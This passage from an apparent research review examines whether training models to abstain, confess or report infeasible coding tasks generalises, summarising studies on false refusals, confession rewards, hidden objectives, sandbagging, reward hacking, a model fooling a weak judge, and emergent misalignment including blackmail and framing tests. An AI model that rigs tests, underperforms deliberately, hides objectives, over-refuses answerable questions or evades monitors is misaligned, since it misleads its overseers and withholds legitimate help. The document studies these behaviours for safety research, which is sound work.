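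As with false aborts, a score of 99% on unanswerable questions means little without a count of false refusals, or abstentions on answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that SelfAware contains 2,337 answerable questions, but Song and colleagues tested only its 1,032 unanswerable ones. Their answerable tests were all in math. Good scores on those tests show that the model doesn't abstain on everything, but a model that abstained whenever there was nothing to calculate would also have scored well.

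The rise from 9% to 99% may also overstate the gain. The 9% was measured after ordinary math training, which had already reduced the model's abstention rate on the unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. When Liang and colleagues gave the SelfAware questions to the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a prompt that permitted abstention, it abstained on 71%. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of the rise may have restored behaviour that the model showed before the math training.

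The prompts for the factual questions very likely invited the model to say "I don't know", though Song and colleagues do not state this. They counted an abstention only if that exact phrase appeared in the box for the final answer. The small math model did this on 16% of the factual questions even after training without unanswerable problems, and it is unlikely to have chosen that wording and format without being told. So the behaviour carried over to a new subject, but probably under the same instruction. The equivalent for a coding agent would be a reporting option that appears in every task, including tasks outside coding. The experiment does not show whether a model would abstain without such an invitation.

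### Math training tested in eight domains

A second experiment with the same math data did count false refusals. Liang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 examples from eight domains, from medicine to ethics. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on math problems alone, about 30% of which were unanswerable. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but "I don't know" to an answerable problem scored −1. On an unanswerable problem, abstaining scored 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a separate verifier model accepted the explanation of what was missing. Correct formatting added 1 point.

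| Training | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and explained correctly | False refusals | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Both, without unanswerable problems in the second stage | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
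| Both, without the penalty for false refusals | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

The full two-stage model is a poor test of transfer because its fine-tuning covered all eight test domains. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone is much more informative because that training used only math problems. Math questions count towards its overall score, but the scores for individual domains imply that they make up only about a third of the test. Even if this version had abstained on every unanswerable math problem, it would have needed to abstain on about 48% of the other unanswerable questions to reach its overall rate of 65.1%. The untrained model abstained on about 11% of those questions. By the same arithmetic, the trained version's false refusals outside math were at most about 19%, compared with 26% before training.

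Training on math alone therefore made this model better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions elsewhere, which a greater readiness to quit would not do by itself. The result comes from one small model, though, and reinforcement learning may mostly have made it act on something it could already detect. When Liang and colleagues instead put five worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, abstention rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, while false refusals rose from 18.8% to 23.2%.

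The model's explanations transferred less well than its abstentions. Without the fine-tuning stage, it gave a correct explanation for only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, so it usually abstained correctly without identifying what was wrong. An infeasibility report also needs the reason, because the user has to know which test to fix or which file is missing.

Without a penalty for false refusals, the model wrongly abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions (last row of the table). The reward used by Song and colleagues also had no such penalty, although most of their runs used a smaller share of unanswerable problems. Their models may well have abstained on many factual questions that had answers, but their study does not give that count.

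Overconfidence spread across domains just as readily. Fine-tuning had taught the model to abstain on 51.9% of unanswerable questions, but a second stage of training on only answerable math problems cut this to 4.4%. Even if all the remaining abstentions were outside math, the model abstained on at most about 7% of the unanswerable questions there. An agent taught to report infeasible tasks could lose the habit in the same way if its developer then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning.

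### False refusals by subject

An average can hide large differences between subjects. The next table compares the untrained model with the full two-stage one.

| Domain | Abstained on unanswerable questions | False refusals | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 6.4% → 68.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% | 46.6% → 71.2% |
| Biology | 20% → 82% | 34% → 25% | 55% → 67% |
| Social bias | 10% → 98% | 34% → 21% | 64% → 78% |
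| Reading comprehension | 2.5% → 76% | 23.5% → 29% | 52.5% → 54% |
| Fact-checking | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% | 28% → 24.5% |
| Medicine | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% | 39% → 43% |
| Ethics | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% | 95% → 87% |
| World knowledge | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39% | 42.5% → 37% |

In math, the domain used for reinforcement learning, abstention rose and false refusals almost disappeared. In world knowledge, the tradeoff was much worse, with false refusals nearly doubling. A trainer who measured false refusals only in math would conclude that the training had removed them. It would be a similar mistake to measure a coding agent's false aborts only on coding tasks and assume that the rate holds for research or office work.

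Liang and colleagues also tested the model on subjects that neither training stage had covered. On specialised questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, correct abstention rose from 39.7% to 45.5%, and false refusals rose from 35.4% to 38.9%. They take this as a sign that abstention transfers, but the two rates rose by similar amounts, and the model still barely distinguished the questions it should refuse from the others. The result was better on questions about less familiar people and things, where correct abstention rose from 35.8% to 60.6% and false refusals only from 8.6% to 12.0%.

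*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. It trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 656 factual questions that all have answers, many of which the models do not know. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. The method then adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it. Here p̂ is the share of right answers among the attempts at that question that did not abstain. If the model makes eight attempts, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions, p̂ is 1/6 and each abstention's advantage rises by 2/3. With five right and one wrong, it falls by 2/3.

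Pan and colleagues tested the models on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets with several kinds of unanswerable question. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are warranted. These are the results on one dataset of each kind.

| Kind of question | Llama-3.1-8B recall | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Qwen3-8B precision |
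|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 65.7% |
| Unclear intent | 92.4% | 77.9% | 85.3% | 98.1% |
| Out-of-date information | 75.1% | 73.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Missing context in math | 63.8% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| False premise | 46.7% | 77.3% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| Subjective | 69.7% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 83.8% |

The two models were trained on the same questions but make different mistakes. Llama fails to abstain on more than a third of the math problems that are unanswerable because they lack context, but it almost never abstains on answerable ones. Qwen3 abstains on every question whose answer nobody knows, but in the same test it makes about one unwarranted abstention for every two warranted ones. Llama has the same recall on that test, so recall alone would not reveal Qwen3's unwarranted abstentions.

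These scores can't show how much transferred, because the comparison has no untrained model. The other training methods used the same questions and often scored similarly. On the math problems with missing context, Llama's combined score for precision and recall was between 75.3 and 78.9 under all five methods. Each result comes from one run, and the method did worse with a weaker adjustment than with none, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

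### When abstention does not carry over

Training on questions about dates had a very different outcome. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which each question comes with a long document and the answer depends on the time period in question. For example, the right response to "Who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967?" is "No Answer", because she divorced in 1965. They trained models by supervised fine-tuning, and also trained small models by reinforcement learning after a short stage of imitating worked reasoning.

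They then tested the models on other kinds of question, including 3,000 from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Of these, 1,531 had no answer in the accompanying passage.

| Qwen2.5 model and training | Abstained on unanswerable SQuAD questions | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 83% | 71% |
| 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 69% | 45% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.3% |
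| 7B, untrained | 13% | 1.3% |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 69% | 22% |

After reinforcement learning, the model answered almost every question. One passage said that pharmacists in the Netherlands often use a symbol called the Bowl of Hygieia. When asked which country no longer uses it, the model answered "Netherlands". Zhou and colleagues describe this as overconfidence and conclude that abstention is difficult to generalise. The untrained model had the opposite problem and abstained on most questions of both kinds.

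After fine-tuning, the 7B model was far more willing to abstain but no better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Its correct abstentions rose from 193 to 1,062, and its false refusals rose from 19 to 330. The odds that it would abstain grew about 16-fold on unanswerable questions and about 22-fold on answerable ones, which is what a general readiness to quit would produce.

The changes were smaller on multiple-choice tests. Zhou and colleagues removed the right option from 12% of the questions, leaving only wrong answers. On MMLU, which covers academic subjects, the fine-tuned 7B model correctly abstained on 42 of about 240 such questions, up from 17 before training. Its false refusals rose from 60 to 92. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, correct abstentions rose from 7 to 33 and false refusals from 44 to 134.

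Reinforcement learning had not taught the small model to abstain well even on the questions about dates. In the easier test set, it abstained on 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions (38%) and wrongly abstained on 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones. When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share of the training set from 12.4% to 50%, the model abstained on every test question.

The rewards help explain this collapse. A correct abstention scored 1, while an answer scored up to 2, depending on how closely it matched the reference. The first run's results imply that its answers to answerable questions earned about 1 on average. At that quality, always answering and always abstaining would earn nearly the same on a training set split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions. Early in training, when the answers were worse, always abstaining would earn more.

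### What could explain the disagreement

| | Song and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of reinforcement learning | Math | Math | Facts | Dates in documents |
| Unanswerable share | 10% in the main runs | About 30% | None, but many beyond the model's knowledge | 12.4% |
| Reward for a right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | Up to 2 |
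| Reward for a correct abstention | 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0, then adjusted | 1 |
| Reward for a false refusal | 0 | −1 | 0, then adjusted | 0 |
| Model size | 1.5B to 8B | 3B | 8B | 1.5B in the transfer tests |
| False refusals outside the training subject | Not measured | Mixed | Vary by model and test | Near zero after reinforcement learning |

The share of unanswerable problems can't explain the difference between the 99% and the 0.7%, because it was about the same in both studies. Model size is a more likely explanation. When 10% of the problems were unanswerable, Song and colleagues' 1.5B model hardly learned to abstain on math, while their larger models did. Zhou and colleagues' small model also learned little abstention that could carry over. But small size doesn't always prevent a model from learning to abstain, since the 1.5B model did so, in math and outside it, when the share rose to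 30%.

The rewards also differ. For the earlier agent that solves half of its feasible tasks, the threshold for reporting is one third with equal rewards, but would rise to one half if a solution earned 2 instead of 1. The reward used by Zhou and colleagues therefore favoured answering more strongly. Their learning rate was also ten times that of Song and colleagues, which may have contributed to the extreme results. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across both datasets.

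Whether abstention carries over may depend less on how similar two subjects are than on how easily the model can recognise that a question has no answer. Abstention failed to carry over between questions about dates and SQuAD questions, though both ask a model to find an answer in a passage. It did carry over between competition math and questions about aliens, which have much less in common. A question about where all aliens live looks unanswerable at a glance, whereas the people who wrote SQuAD's unanswerable questions deliberately made them resemble answerable ones. Similarly, a coding agent trained to report infeasible tasks might also report that it can't make a booking when the booking system is plainly offline, but miss a subtle contradiction in a contract.

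The studies may disagree partly because they measured abstention differently. If Zhou and colleagues had counted only correct abstentions, which rose from 13% to 69%, their fine-tuned 7B model would also have seemed to show strong transfer. Nobody knows how many answerable factual questions the model in the other study refused. The two sets of results might look more alike if both studies had counted correct abstentions and refusals of answerable questions.

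### How the ability to answer transfers

Skill at answering can carry over even when abstention does not. After reinforcement learning on the easier questions about dates, a model gave exactly correct responses to 29.8% of the harder set, slightly more than the 26.7% for a model trained on the harder set. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The model trained on the harder questions got 27.9% of the easier set right, compared with 42.7% for the model trained on the easier set. Zhou and colleagues also give examples of the model answering ordinary SQuAD questions correctly although it could no longer recognise unanswerable ones. An agent could similarly get better at unfamiliar work while getting worse at judging when to stop.

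The training method affects how much of this skill the model keeps. Liang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with additional supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning about the same math problems. The fine-tuned model abstained on 78.4% of unanswerable questions, compared with 68.1% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. But it correctly answered only 47.1% of answerable questions, compared with 57.2%, and it wrongly refused more of them. Imitating another model's abstentions may teach a model to abstain where that model would, even when its own knowledge is different.

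Pan and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their two models. With Llama, reinforcement learning under a fixed reward gave 54% accuracy on questions about recent facts, compared with 40% for supervised fine-tuning that taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed. With Qwen3, the figures were 90% and 89%. The advantage of reinforcement learning may be small for a model that already follows instructions well.

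Some of the apparent loss of skill is unwillingness to answer. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the version whose reinforcement learning included no unanswerable problems answered almost everything and got 67.5% of answerable questions right. The full model got 57.2% of them right and wrongly abstained on 20.4%. If the two were equally able on the questions that both answered, the full model could have got about half of its false refusals right by trying. It would probably have got the other half wrong, so saying "I don't know" to those was reasonable. An equivalent check for a coding agent would be to make it continue after each abort on a feasible task and count how many of those tasks it then solves.

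## Experiments that train models to admit errors and misconduct

Unlike a model that declines to answer a question, a coding agent may already have done something wrong, such as rigging a test or guessing a password, before it reports that a task is infeasible. An honest report may therefore have to include an admission. Several groups have trained models to admit one kind of failure and then tested whether those models are truthful about other kinds.

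### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, using supervised learning. The conversations cover 385 high-school questions, each answered once correctly and once falsely. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. In one example, the model gives the wrong term for the death of cells through injury, then admits that it was not telling the truth. The training covered both the original answer and the honest reply, so the model learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, it answered falsely 39% of the time and correctly said whether its answer was true 96% of the time.

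Li and colleagues then tested the model on four long tasks of 20 to 150 turns, in which it used tools or talked with a user. In the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, they gave the model a second objective that the user would not have wanted and ordered it to keep that objective secret. In comparison runs, the model had only the ordinary task. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it was pursuing a secret objective.

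They scored the replies with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of admissions that are true) and recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits). The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect F1 score is 1, and a model that never makes a true admission scores 0. Each task had 200 interrogations with a hidden objective and 200 without. If the model admitted to an objective in 194 of those with one and 2 of those without, precision would be 99%, recall 97% and F1 0.98.

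The average F1 was 0 before training and 0.98 after, with false admissions in at most 1% of the comparison interrogations. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none before training. When the system prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, the trained model revealed just as much on three of the four tasks. The training conversations contained no tools, secrets or orders to conceal anything, so the tendency to admit things generalised far beyond the training data, though unevenly. The model was also more truthful when asked about its transparency or its compliance with rules, but less so when asked whether it had done harm.

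Part of the change may have come from the model becoming less obedient. Its instructions stated the objective and told the model to hide it, so the model had to disobey them to admit the objective. Li and colleagues separately tested the model on conflicts between a system instruction and a user's request, and it followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. They think this decline probably contributed to the admissions but was not the main cause.

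Also, the admissions described what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. The model's success rate on the hidden objectives ranged from 45% to 100%, and an admission counted as correct in the F1 score even if the model had tried the objective and failed. An infeasibility report has to describe the agent's own actions and their results, which is harder to get right than repeating an instruction.

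### Admission without restraint

After training, GPT-4.1's tendency to admit wrongdoing transferred, but it still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before, and a monitoring model did not catch it significantly more often. The lack of restraint is less surprising given that the training never rewarded restraint, and even taught the model to answer falsely and then admit it.

An abort reward gives an agent some incentive to change its conduct, at least in coding, because the agent has to give up a rigged solution to earn the reward. Li and colleagues' result doesn't show whether restraint learned this way would extend beyond coding. But it shows that a model can become almost perfectly candid about an objective while still pursuing it, so a test of an abort reward outside coding has to measure what the agent did as well as what it said.

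*Split Personality Training* (2026) deliberately separates honesty training from the model's conduct. It puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model works, so training the adapter can neither improve nor worsen that conduct. According to the paper, the method of Li and colleagues trains the same weights that the model uses for normal work, so it could in theory damage performance. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks once they prompted the model to reason step by step.

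### Honesty training on models that lie

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, tested a broader set of methods. In some of their training examples, a model answers honestly although its system prompt encourages deception. In others, the model has already deceived the user and confesses when asked. Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran the study, reports that training on confessions in ordinary chat format raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training. Three of the five used models that the researchers had first trained to lie. For example, a model trained to lie about one fact might lie less about it after being trained to be honest about unrelated matters.

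It is hard to know whether a model trained to lie is really lying. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, but the training may have changed its belief or taught it a reflex. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveyed seven families of models built for research on lying and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If the same is true of Anthropic's models, some of the rise to 52% may come from the models regaining old knowledge rather than becoming more honest.

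*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor political topics. These models sometimes state the censored facts anyway, which shows that they retain the information. The researchers fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on general honesty data that did not cover the censored topics, in formats adapted from Wang and colleagues. They then asked 90 sensitive questions ten times each and counted how many established facts appeared in the answers. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave 26% of the facts before the fine-tuning and 73% after it.

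However, training on ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, though honesty data worked better. Any further training may reduce censorship somewhat. Africa and Pfau (2026) found the same effect in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on its own reasoning about whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. Some versions learned from reasoning that ended in the right answer and others from reasoning that ended in the wrong one. On the same 90 political questions, four versions gave the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether their training answers had been true or false.

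An experiment on abort rewards would need a similar control. If a coding agent became more candid about legal work after training that included infeasible tasks, researchers would have to show that the same amount of training on solvable tasks alone did not have the same effect.

They would also have to count false admissions, for the same reason they have to count false aborts. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter model, before any honesty training, whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Honesty training made that model somewhat better at judging its answers but didn't help the 32-billion-parameter one. In lie-detection research that Anthropic published in August 2026, models fine-tuned to say whether they had lied generalised poorly to other kinds of lie. On those, they barely beat models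 that had only been prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them. A model's willingness to admit lies may generalise more easily than its ability to recognise them.

### Marks's condition

Marks proposes that honesty training generalises only if the model would otherwise have been dishonest in the training setting. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest, because it would have said so anyway. Similarly, in the theory section's formula for reinforcement learning, the push on a verdict is zero when the model always gives that verdict.

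As evidence, Marks cites a version of the experiment by Li and colleagues that trained the model only on its admissions, not on its false answers. GPT-4.1 was already honest about whether the answers were true, so this training had no dishonesty to correct, and Marks reports that it had almost no effect on the later tests. Marks knew of the result from private correspondence with an author, and Li and colleagues have since published it in slightly less absolute terms. Detection of hidden objectives fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and questioning recovered no details on any of them.

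Other results from the same paper help to explain this. When Li and colleagues trained the model only to give false answers, without admissions, its accuracy in judging its own answers fell from 99% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). So the full training seems to have made the model less honest and corrected this at the same time. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, while still training only on the admissions, partly restored the effect.

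The comparison has a weakness. Training on false answers also made the model less obedient to its system prompt, so leaving it out removes both the dishonesty and the disobedience, and either could account for the lost effect. A further experiment is harder to explain by disobedience. Li and colleagues chose exam questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, mostly with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. In one version of the training, the model called the correct answer true and its usual mistake false. Another version reversed these judgements. The spread of honesty mostly disappeared when the model gave accurate judgements that it did not believe, and largely came back when it gave inaccurate ones that it believed.

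Africa and Pfau found a faint sign of the same thing. They trained a model on 34 persuasive but false answers, which often contradicted what the model seemed to represent internally as true. The model became more likely to repeat the government's framing, which had not happened with any other version of their training. A separate test of lying under pressure showed no change, so even training on these apparent lies generalised only weakly.

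*Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, a 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, seems to contradict part of this. It concludes that honesty training generalizes better when it is "off policy", meaning that the model trains on text it did not produce itself. In the original experiment, admitting mistakes that merely appeared in the conversation had worked much worse than admitting mistakes that the model had learned to make. Two of the follow-up's three authors also worked on the original. Marks's condition is a reasonable working hypothesis, but the evidence for it comes mainly from variations on one small dataset.

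### Confessions with a reward of their own

OpenAI's method uses reinforcement learning, so it is closer to an abort reward. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks the model for a confession, in which it lists everything the answer should have done, judges whether the answer did so, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated and admits it receives both rewards.

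Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning with a coding example in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of passing them with a trick, so the trick has the higher expected reward. Even if a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, the agent does better to confess honestly, provided that the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. This should be easy to achieve, because an agent that rigged a test can point to what it did.

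An abort reward lacks this separation, so a report has to earn more than rigging would. But an abort reward can discourage rigging, whereas a confession leaves the agent with whatever the rigging earned. OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it."

Barak and colleagues used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions, to see whether the model being trained would learn to fool the confession judge as well. The task was to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures to follow the word counts.

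OpenAI also tested the model on tasks that differed from its training tasks and were designed to provoke misconduct. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often it misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misconduct.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to identify the misconduct and accept that it had failed an objective because of it, and less likely to say it was unsure. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, because it rarely accused itself falsely even before training.

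Most of the evaluations improved, but one on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, appeared to get worse. In that test the model learns that OpenAI will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. The researchers read the failed confessions and found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. A coding agent could make a similar partial admission by reporting that a task is infeasible without mentioning that it had first tried to disable the tests.

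### Honesty or thoroughness

Marks doubts that OpenAI's gains reflect greater honesty. The untrained model already confessed fairly well, and nothing in the training seems to have encouraged it to lie in a confession, so by Marks's condition there was little to correct. Marks at first suspected that the model had adapted to the preferences of the judge that scored its confessions. Gabriel Wu replied that the evaluations used a different judge, which checked for one specific kind of misconduct in each test. Marks accepted this and settled on the explanation that training makes confessions more thorough.

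Wu and Boaz Barak conceded that they had examined the untrained model's failed confessions and found no deliberate omissions. Barak agreed that the tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, not dishonest confessions about it. Wu added that the training judge tended to favour longer confessions, and that false confessions had risen slightly on some evaluations, as one would expect if the model were just listing more possible faults. But Wu would not rule out that honesty had also improved, and argued that trying harder to find the truth is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

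Wu's best evidence is the experiment with the weak judge, because the model discovered its trick without being taught it and still learned to confess. However, nobody has run a control that repeats the training on the word-count task without the confession reward. The OpenAI researchers expected confessions to be less accurate without that reward. Marks weakly expected them to improve anyway, because models in unpublished coding experiments had not become more secretive about their tricks as they learned them.

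A commenter on the forum copy of the post by Barak and colleagues objects that honest confessions may not stay easy to verify. If some faults are hard for people to notice, a model could learn to confess only those a human checker would have spotted. It would look honest in training, and its judge would have no simple way to tell otherwise. On infeasible coding tasks, such an agent might report missing packages, which are easy to confirm, but omit subtle contradictions in a specification.

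OpenAI's experiments also provide little evidence about transfer from a single domain. Barak and colleagues favour adding confessions to every kind of reinforcement learning task, partly so that the model doesn't learn to confess only in special settings. An abort reward used only in coding tasks would lack that safeguard.

### When infeasible coding tasks meet the condition

No one has tested Marks's condition on infeasible coding tasks, so its application here is an inference. These tasks should meet the condition if the agent would otherwise game the tests or claim success, but not if it already reports the problem. The table extends this inference to some intermediate cases.

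| What the agent does on infeasible tasks before training | Dishonesty to correct? | Likely effect of an abort reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always games the tests or claims success | Yes | None at first, because there are no reports to reinforce |
| Sometimes does this and sometimes reports the problem | Yes | The best chance of wider honesty |
| Games the tests but openly says so | Little | Less gaming, with no clear reason for wider honesty |
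| Admits failure but doesn't find the cause | Little | Better diagnosis of obstacles |
| Always reports the problem | No | Very little |

The top row is a problem only for reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning can supply the missing examples. Most of the experiments on admission used supervised fine-tuning, with OpenAI's as the main exception, so their results may not apply to abort rewards. A trainer could combine the methods by first fine-tuning the agent on a few honest reports and then rewarding it for making more.

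Training would teach less to an agent that already behaves well. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 hand tasks to a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. If GPT-5 reported the problem whenever it didn't cheat, the factor h(1 − h) from the theory section would fall from about 0.25 to 0.08. Offering an easy way to report would make the agent more honest on those tasks immediately, but it would also reduce the initial effect of training to about a third. To keep teaching honesty, a trainer would have to look for infeasible tasks on which the agent still cheats.

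The exam-question experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the rewarded reports should also match what the agent believes. The simplest abort reward doesn't meet this requirement, because it rewards the agent with the one-third threshold for declaring some tasks infeasible when it thinks they can probably be done. For that agent, the penalty of 0.5 for a false abort would remove this incentive.

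## Experiments on how narrow lessons in bad and good conduct spread

Rewarding an agent for aborting affects what it does as well as what it admits. Most of the evidence on how conduct learned in coding spreads to other work comes from experiments that train models to behave badly. Experiments on good conduct have had more mixed results, so good conduct may not spread as far.

### Insecure code and harmless cheating

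In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from one narrow kind of misconduct to others, often worse, is known as emergent misalignment. According to a summary in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the rate of misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks rose from 0% to about 20%.

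Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The second is more informative because the assistant's answers were identical to those that had caused broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving flawed code doesn't imply the assistant is malicious when the user asks for it for a good reason.

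In the follow-up by Dubiński and colleagues, that control also showed some misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data behaved well on the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were wrapped in text that resembled the training prompts. GPT-4o, tested in the same way, gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time. A legitimate reason therefore prevented most of the spread, though GPT-4.1 still showed some when the context resembled its training.

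*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, studied behaviour closer to test gaming. It fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant exploiting how its work is scored, on tasks where this harms nobody. Some but not all of the models became misaligned in other ways. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, reproduced the effect and noted that similar examples without the cheating do not cause it. It also produced some misalignment by training on data that contained no misconduct, in which the assistant professed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, though training on popular tastes had no such effect.

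One explanation is that a model learns to imitate characters from its original training text, and training on misconduct strengthens the characters who would behave that way, along with the rest of their behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

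Other researchers doubt that one bad character explains all of the spread. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to give more bad advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for such broad spread is still contested.

### Cheating learned through reinforcement learning

Most of these models learned by imitating examples, whereas an abort reward reinforces an agent's own attempts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this result at the UK AI Security Institute with models anyone can download, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

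The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems with a vulnerable grader. A model could cheat the grader by, for example, quitting the program before the tests ran or returning an object that compares as equal to anything. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described these tricks but asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but the model had first been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about them.

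The table shows runs in which the model learned to cheat. Of the runs with prompts, it includes only some of those with the most egregious misconduct. In the monitoring test, the model can use blackmail to stop a system that would detect misaligned AI from being introduced. In the framing test, it can invent a legal violation by a human colleague to expand its own role.

| Source of the tricks | Model | Average of six tests | Monitoring test | Framing test |
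|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Much of the spread comes from a single test, the framing test. Without it, the average in the first document run of Olmo 7B would be about 2.4%. That model's increase is also hard to interpret, because a comparison version trained on the same problems without the vulnerabilities also became more prone to misconduct. For Olmo 32B, the increase over a comparison model of this kind was statistically significant.

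The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, but its misconduct elsewhere barely increased. In another set of runs, which accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, its misconduct score fell significantly. With documents alone, neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, so those runs can't show whether cheating leads to other misconduct. Unlike the Olmo models, the GPT-OSS models had already gone through OpenAI's full post-training, which may have made them more resistant. A commercial coding agent would have had similar training before any training with an abort reward, so the reward might also have little effect, good or bad, on its conduct outside coding.

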